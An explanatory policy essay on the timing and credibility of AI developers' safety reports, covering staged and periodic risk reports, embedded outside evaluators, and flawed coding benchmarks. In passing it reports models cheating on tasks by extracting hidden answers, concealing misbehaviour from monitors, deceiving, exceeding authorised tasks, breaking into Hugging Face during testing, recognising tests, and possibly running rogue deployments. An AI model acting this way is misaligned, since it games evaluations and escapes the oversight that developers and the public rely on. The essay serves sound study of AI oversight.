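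The case also assumes that the report is informative, which is more doubtful. Wan and colleagues report that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, among the companies in the 2025 Index, published results on how well their safeguards worked. If a report is too vague to learn from, all five reasons are weaker. Customers can't use it to compare models, and a developer that has committed itself to nothing specific can add flattering details later. A vague report published on time would still suggest that the developer had done some testing before launch, but it wouldn't have reassured Bankston, who also objected that results were missing from Google's card.

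Finally, someone has to be able to act on the report. Customers can choose another model without a regulator's help, so the first reason still holds when the harm would fall on the customer. Governments have to deal with harm to everyone else, and their powers may be limited. MultiState points out that SB 53, unlike an earlier California bill, doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause. The state can fine a company for publishing no report, but a company that reports a serious danger on time has met that duty. It could still be in legal trouble if the report showed that it had broken its own safety policy, which Transformer notes the bill would require it to follow.

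*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, warns that "transparency alone is insufficient". Its example is the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, quotes the warning in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

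If nobody can act on a report when it comes out, pressure for changes achieves nothing and a warning about published weights is useless. Proof of early testing and protection against selective reporting still have some value, because legislators can use an honest record later. Ziosi and colleagues see gathering evidence about AI risks for future policies as a main purpose of SB 53.

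## The case for publishing later or on a regular schedule

A record that legislators consult years later doesn't have to come out on launch day, and some developers and testers think launch day is the wrong deadline. Google thinks the full report should come out with the finished product, which may arrive months after people start using a preview. The testing nonprofit METR worries more about the months before launch, when only the developer has the model, so it wants much of the information earlier.

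### Google's staged reports

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the company's reporting policy. Google publishes a short card with "essential information" on a model's limitations and safety, which it may update as the model changes. A detailed technical report follows once per model family. Google promised that the report for the 2.5 family would come after the models reached general availability, but gave no date.

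Google tests for the most severe dangers on a separate timetable. For each danger, it defines a critical capability level, the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below that level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes no model it builds before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore doesn't run every test on every model, although it also tests after an unusually large jump in ability.

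After testing Gemini 2.0, for example, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. 2.5 Pro did stay below all of them in testing, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. Google could no longer assume that its next model would stay below the critical level for hacking, so it repeated some of the hacking tests on the next version and planned to test more often.

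All of this depends on abilities growing gradually, which they don't always do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) judges that Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview equalled several ordinary releases. If Google made a similar leap between rounds, someone would have to notice, probably from ordinary benchmarks, that the new model needed the full set of tests.

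### A model that changes during its preview

One practical argument for waiting is that a preview keeps changing, so a long report on it soon describes a model no longer in use. Google's model card covers two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled March 25 and May 6.

| Test | March 25 version | May 6 version |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
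| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Hacking challenges solved | 21 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench, average score) | 0.73 | No result |
| Acting without detection | 2 of 5 | No result |
| Biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Expert assessment | No result |

Some capability scores rose or fell by several points in 42 days. Google measured both versions on nearly all of its capability benchmarks and repeated its automated checks for harmful content. However, of the four severe dangers in its framework, it retested only hacking, and only in part. The hacking scores barely changed, so the March results for the other three dangers probably still held in May, but readers have to infer this from the hacking results alone.

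The gap also exists because biology evaluations take more work. A computer can grade a coding benchmark overnight, while experts have to read and judge the model's answers about biology. Repeating that review every six weeks may look wasteful when the version will soon be replaced, but people were using both versions. They would learn little about the one they had relied on in April from a thorough report on the finished model.

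OpenAI has had a similar dispute over testing unfinished versions of its models. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions it tests are nearly identical to the ones it releases, but outsiders can't confirm that without results for both.

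Anthropic found a way to report on a changing model without waiting for the final version. For Claude Opus 4.5, it tested several snapshots, including some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on hacking. Anthropic used the best score from any snapshot in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, which gives a cautious estimate of what the model might do. This method works well for reporting risks if the developer explains which snapshot produced each score, but it would be misleading in an advertisement because no single snapshot achieved them all. Developers therefore have much less reason to withhold results from a changing model than to label them carefully.

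### Errors in the first edition

Hurried documents contain mistakes, and Anthropic's published correction logs are useful evidence of them. The most serious entry for Opus 4.5, dated November 24, 2025, concerns ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. The system card originally reported the model's scores on the public test questions and said that Anthropic had trained it only on the separate training questions, but the training data had also included the public test questions. Anthropic replaced the scores with ones from a semi-private set of puzzles that it hadn't used in training.

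The other corrections to that card mostly fixed typos and wrong figure numbers. The log also includes additions, such as a new benchmark and a paragraph confirming that Anthropic still didn't train on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a more embarrassing correction to its summary of alignment risk.

Another week of checking might well have caught these errors. But Anthropic corrected the puzzle scores in the same month it published the card, and a number that is wrong for at most a few weeks probably does less damage than a report that is missing for months. Publishing sooner also lets readers help find mistakes.

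More time doesn't reliably produce a sound report, either. In February 2026 Anthropic published a long risk report that it hadn't tied to any launch. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The section drew on a staff survey about how useful the model was, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. Fixing a weak survey takes more than the proofreading that would correct a mislabelled figure.

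### How long testers get

There is better evidence that testers are short of time. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, according to The Decoder, but gave testers only days with o3, which it released in April 2025. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. They also often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

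These figures measure different things, so they don't form a neat trend. The six months cover all of GPT-4's testing, the four weeks are one organisation's access to one model, and the accounts of "days" come from testers who may have had the least time. Still, nobody in these sources reports having more time than before.

OpenAI responded in 2025 that automation had made testing faster. This is plausible for benchmarks that a computer can run and grade, but less convincing for specialised tests, in which staff build a custom dataset and retrain the model on it to see what a determined attacker could get the model to do. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

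Some measurements may remain uncertain even with enough time. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure robust. A few more weeks might have helped it build tasks that are harder to cheat on, but the main difficulty was deciding how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

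Anthropic's own deadlines probably provide the best evidence that hurry lowers quality. The company used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But this also suggests that a regular schedule can rush testing, since that deadline was not tied to a launch.

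### A launch that waited

If careful testing takes six weeks and the launch is three weeks away, the developer can publish the results late or postpone the launch. People who defend late reports tend to treat the launch date as fixed.

OpenAI, a leading developer under heavy competition, gave up a model release in September 2026 because of what its tests had found. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included deception and trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

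OpenAI already had bad results, so its decision doesn't show that a developer would wait just to finish its tests. A company with incomplete results and no obvious problem faces a harder choice, because every week of delay costs money and the missing tests will probably turn out fine. OpenAI's decision was also voluntary. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomes it but argues that such choices shouldn't depend on the company alone.

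Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, points out in the same collection that the information released so far doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. A rule requiring a report at launch wouldn't provide this information, because GPT-6.1 Astra never launched. The worse a model does in its tests, the less likely the developer is to release it, and the less likely such a rule is to make the results public. This matters because an unreleased model can still cause harm.

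### Danger before launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing AI models before public release is not enough. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's own computers.

Criminals or a foreign government could steal a model that isn't on sale. Withdrawing a model from use doesn't remove that danger, because the files still exist. Employees could misuse the model for their own ends, with nobody outside the company aware that it existed. Or the model could act against its developer's wishes, by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. A test shortly before launch can't prevent an employee's misuse in the previous three months. METR therefore wants developers to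 test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely, and to tell the public how they manage models that aren't on sale.

When METR published this argument in January 2025, much of it was a forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He means that a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or in the developer's own tests.

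METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. For misalignment risk, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public.

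Part of the reason is that the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving and trying to conceal it. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it meant the monitoring worked. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may be behaving better or hiding its misbehavior better. METR thinks nobody can tell which from a traditional test before launch, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

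METR's argument is convincing for theft, misuse by staff and misaligned agents. It is much weaker for misuse by customers, because fraudsters and would-be poisoners get access at launch. METR concedes this in a footnote, saying that testing before launch is likely necessary but insufficient. The argument is also irrelevant to a business choosing a coding model, because businesses can't buy internal models.

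METR also doesn't ask developers to announce every new ability immediately. It compares their position to that of a security researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw in widely used software until there is a fix. Thieves are also less likely to target a model they don't know about. Both are reasons to publish reports at intervals rather than continuously disclose what the developer is building.

### Anthropic's periodic reports

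Anthropic now publishes such a report, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. It must cover all the company's public models. It must also cover internal models that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous than those in earlier reports, either because they might act against human wishes or because they could automate research. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own must be included too. The company must describe the tests, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

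The August 2026 report included much that a launch report would probably have left out. It described an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, as thezvi reports. If Anthropic had to publish only when it launched a model, it could have used Model 2 for years without publishing anything about it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

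The report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on it. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with unfiltered access at roughly 50,000. A launch report on one model could easily miss this, because the model was working normally and the mistake was in how the company ran its platforms.

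A slower timetable can also make a report more thorough. Anthropic (2025) completed the main draft of its pilot report on August 20, sent it to METR and an internal review team, and revised it in response. A developer would struggle to fit this review and revision into the last few days before a launch.

The drawback of a periodic report is that it is always somewhat out of date. Anthropic published its August report on August 14, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but the report covered the company's models and practices only up to July 15. Anthropic's policy allows this 30-day gap so that authors don't have to add last-minute changes. Mowshowitz thought a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

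The wait can be much longer than a month. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on July 1 that covers everything up to June 1, and its staff start using a new model on June 2. The next report may not come until January 1, so the public could wait seven months to read about that model. The February 2026 report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had the much stronger Mythos Preview, to which neither the report nor the review applied. METR's own study has the same weakness. METR published it on May 19, 64 days after the period it covered, and warned that the danger would grow substantially within months.

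Anthropic has partly dealt with this by adding exceptions to its schedule. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it must publish one within 30 days. But the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. The company could therefore decide slowly and use the model in the meantime without breaking the policy.

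A schedule also leaves the company to choose much of what it discloses. On September 2, less than three weeks after the August report, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how many times in the past year one of its internal models had acted outside the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. Regular publication makes it harder for a company to say nothing at all, but it doesn't force the company to answer a critic's question.

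For these reasons, scheduled reports seem more useful as an addition to launch reports than as a replacement for them. Anthropic uses them as an addition, and still publishes a system card with each new model. Its Risk Reports cover only catastrophic dangers. They don't treat hacking as a core threat, which Mowshowitz finds odd, and they aren't meant to help customers compare products. Someone deciding whether to use a model in the week it launches still needs a report on that model by then.

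### A short report at launch and a full one later

A developer could keep that document to a few pages at launch and commit to publishing a full report by a fixed date. The short version would identify the exact snapshot tested, list every risk test the developer had started, give the dates of the tests, and report the main result for each severe danger or state that the test was unfinished.

This would keep most of the benefits of a launch-day deadline. Customers would learn about serious problems before they built anything on the model. By giving the test dates, the developer would commit to a specific claim that it tested the model before release. The list would also make it hard to drop an awkward result later, because readers of the full report would notice if, say, a hacking test were missing. But for a month or two, readers would lack the detail they need to judge whether the tests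 were any good.

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to this in content. It separates the two versions and marks the tests that Google didn't repeat. But Google published the card after people were already using the model, and tied the technical report to general availability, which it could declare whenever it liked. A promise to publish "within 60 days of launch" would be much firmer than "after general availability", and would still leave time for careful writing.

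Developers can evidently publish more than a few pages about a model while it is still in preview. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* on June 26, 2026, the day it opened the model to a small group of trusted partners and before the model's planned general availability.

The two-stage arrangement is least suitable for models whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall the copies if the full report reveals a danger. For such a model, an unfinished test for biological weapons risks would be a reason to postpone the release.

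## The case for outside testing before launch

A developer usually evaluates its own model. It picks the tests, runs them and chooses which results to publish, and it earns more if the model looks safe. Supporters of outside testing conclude that even a report published by launch is weak evidence. They want people who don't work for the developer to examine the model before launch.

A developer can mislead readers without lying. Suppose its staff try for two days to get a model to plan a biological attack and fail. An outside specialist might have succeeded on the third day with a better prompt. The staff can truthfully report that they found no serious danger, and they have little reason to keep trying because success would delay the launch. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection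 against "self-confirmation".

In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that only some of the 13 companies in their index let third-party evaluators assess models before deployment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. How much these evaluators can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

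### Three levels of access

An evaluator with the least access uses the model as a customer would. The evaluator needs nobody's permission and can test rival models the same way, as Artificial Analysis does. But customers get a version with safeguards. If that version refuses to help with a computer attack, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it. This matters because someone may later get around the safeguards or steal the model. Customer access also starts at launch, which is too late to affect the decision to release.

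Evaluators with more access get the model before launch, sometimes with its safeguards removed. OpenAI let specialists in hacking and biology test versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which might show that it was deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that answers any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice.

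Evaluators may get an early snapshot of a model, which leaves more time for testing but may differ from the released version, or a nearly final one, which is likely to be closer to the release but leaves less time. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said that outside evaluators had received both kinds for o3.

Evaluators get the deepest access inside the company, where they can read records and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that a test shortly before launch comes too late for some dangers. It adds that the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn that from the model alone. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, so a test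 of the final snapshot couldn't have caught it.

Some evaluators review the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI showed evaluators its methods and results. Over several weeks, the evaluators recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Such a review is much cheaper than a new experiment, but the evaluators have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as described.

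Deeper access has often come with less freedom to publish. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and results from any unreleased version were confidential. Read literally, this rule covers results from an early snapshot or a version without safeguards, even after the finished model is on sale. Evaluators therefore had the least right to discuss their most informative tests. OpenAI did approve several reports, including METR's on GPT-5.

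### METR's review of Anthropic's records

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the danger that a model acting on its own would help bring about a later catastrophe. METR saw an unredacted draft, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also draws on an internal Anthropic review, sample data from alignment tests and Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions.

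One assumption on the checklist was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for writing down bad intentions. That penalty might teach a model to leave such intentions out of its written reasoning, which would then be a poor way to catch them. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could hardly have discovered this.

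An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in a way that Anthropic's tests would reveal.

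Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one and that publishing the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. This kind of review lets readers trust a redacted report somewhat more without seeing the removed details. METR gave a similar assurance in its 2026 study of four developers, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted.

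METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview by the time it published. Much of the review therefore depends on Anthropic having answered honestly.

Anthropic read the review under a confidentiality agreement before publication and made no changes. METR published it on October 28, 2025, after customers had been using both models for months. The review improved Anthropic's report but came too late to influence either launch.

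### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

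If METR found a type of attack that Anthropic's monitoring never catches, a veto would let Anthropic suppress the finding. With a narrow redaction, Anthropic could remove the details an attacker would need, but readers would still learn that the monitoring has a gap. This works only if the redactions stay narrow, because readers would have only the evaluator's word if the company could remove all the evidence.

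OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced more limited agreements with four organisations. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Constantin (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if evaluators find the flaw shortly before a launch, even a short delay could mean that customers start using the model without knowing about it.

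The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
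- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The other three evaluators are closer to independent assessors, but OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use. They aren't designed to show the public whether a particular model is ready for launch.

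Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

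Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides whether they may see more. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If that model is seriously deceptive, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public won't. This is a considerable weakness for anyone who shares METR's worry that models can be dangerous before launch.

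Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. The new terms seem better than those in the 2025 contracts, since a right to request redactions gives OpenAI less control than a right to approve the whole publication.

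### The UK institute's report on Astra

The UK government's AI Security Institute published results on two OpenAI models before any of these agreements had produced a report. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. OpenAI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, giving the institute access that no customer had. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show what the public version could do to a real company.

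The institute published its hacking results on December 1. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and GPT-6 Astra before that, so customers had both models before they could read the results.

It is unclear when the institute's access began, but it had evidently tested GPT-6.2 Astra well before December. On November 21, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and discussed its findings, including misaligned behaviour that the institute had discovered. If the card came out with the model, as system cards usually do, the institute must have had some version of the model before launch. OpenAI's card therefore made at least one of the institute's alignment findings public before the institute published its separate report on hacking.

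The same card rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Before the first Astra model came out, OpenAI had warned that it couldn't rule out this rating. So people who read OpenAI's documents at launch knew about the danger in general terms. The institute believes its result supports the rating.

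It is unclear whether OpenAI had the institute's hacking results when it decided to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The results may have informed the decision if OpenAI had them by then, but the public had to wait for them either way. A developer could clear this up by stating in its launch report when each outside evaluator got access and delivered its findings. Those dates would also show when an evaluator got access late, as the institute did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

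Other evaluators' work has also fed into launch documents. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organization's July 2026 findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, covering deception and sabotage, among its contributions to system cards. Customers are likely to look at a system card first, but the developer writes it and may reduce weeks of outside work to a paragraph. Separate publication gives readers detail that a one-word rating leaves out. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the security firm's hard hacking challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

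### Dependence on the developer

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

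Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is misleading, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank has no power to remove its supervisor.

The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise the company is less convincing. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and kept both the original and updated versions online so that readers could see what had changed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But that report wasn't tied to a launch, and nobody knows how either side would behave if METR's findings threatened a release worth billions of dollars.

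Money creates a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. An evaluator that wants another contract may still hesitate to embarrass its client. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated, but one evaluator it has chosen, Accenture, is a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI. Such an evaluator could lose business if it persuaded its clients that AI was dangerous.

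Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and equipment, but OpenAI still decides which models and records Transluce can see. Dependence on access therefore seems a harder problem than payment. Only a legal right to access would remove it, though an evaluator can at least make it visible by reporting each time a developer refuses access, as Transluce plans to.

### Little time and few evaluators

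Outside tests can also be shallow, because testers get little time. METR tested o3 and o4-mini in a hurry and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A rushed outside test may do more harm than a rushed internal one, because readers are likely to put more trust in a low danger score from an independent organisation.

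Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, an extra week of the same tests won't help much. Evaluators would learn more from records of how the model behaved in ordinary internal use, which is a good argument for giving them access inside the company.

The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to fix. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team at Anthropic has just six people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. It also acknowledged that no standards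 yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

If models are released at the pace of the Gemini 4 series, requiring outside testing of every model before launch would probably lead to either long queues or superficial checks. It would make more sense to reserve the deepest testing for models much more capable than their predecessors and for those whose weights the developer plans to publish.

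### Why outsiders need the developer's report

Even a skilled and independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. METR reviewed Anthropic's report in much this way in 2025, going claim by claim. An evaluator can't disprove much if a developer claims only that its model is "safe", but can look for a counterexample if the developer claims that the model can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The public also needs to see the claim to know what the evaluator has confirmed.

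Outside testing can't replace publication by launch. Transluce says its own work "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency". Its pilot will run into January, so the results will come too late for a customer choosing a model in December. A developer's report is still useful to that customer without outside testing, although it deserves less trust. An outside evaluation doesn't help the customer choose if it stays confidential or comes out long after launch.

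## What makes a capability measurement trustworthy

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company credit for publishing precise figures by launch. People who prefer to wait for a thorough report, or who want outsiders to do the testing, doubt that precision is enough. A coding score reported as 80.9% can be wrong by far more than a tenth of a point if the questions are faulty, the setup is unusual or the model has seen the answers.

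### Whether the test measures the skill

A test is valid if it measures what its name suggests. When Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, invited proposals for new AI tests, it explained that a model with a high score should do well at the real work and a model with a low score should do badly.

For a long time SWE-bench Verified seemed to be a valid test of programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers then routinely quoted their scores when they released new models.

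OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault was a hidden test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One problem asks for a diagram tool that can read Python's type hints. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Other tests checked for things missing from the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that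 bug and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% it found faulty isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so it was already close to the limit for a model without luck or inside knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group, now has the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own results on the test.

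OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. A model can do this partly because some of the tests were too loose and accepted incomplete fixes. The total score doesn't show whether loose tests raised it more than overly strict tests lowered it.

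OpenAI has a stake in how coding tests rate its models, but its examples come from public code that anyone can check. More worryingly, SWE-bench Verified had already been through a careful expert review, so developers who quote a popular benchmark in good faith can't assume that somebody has made sure it works.

Validity is harder still to establish for dangerous skills, because nobody can test a model on a real attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body, describes three substitutes:

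- In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous.
- In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests a particular skill that experts think amateurs lack, such as the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon.
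- In a threat simulation, novices try to carry out a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

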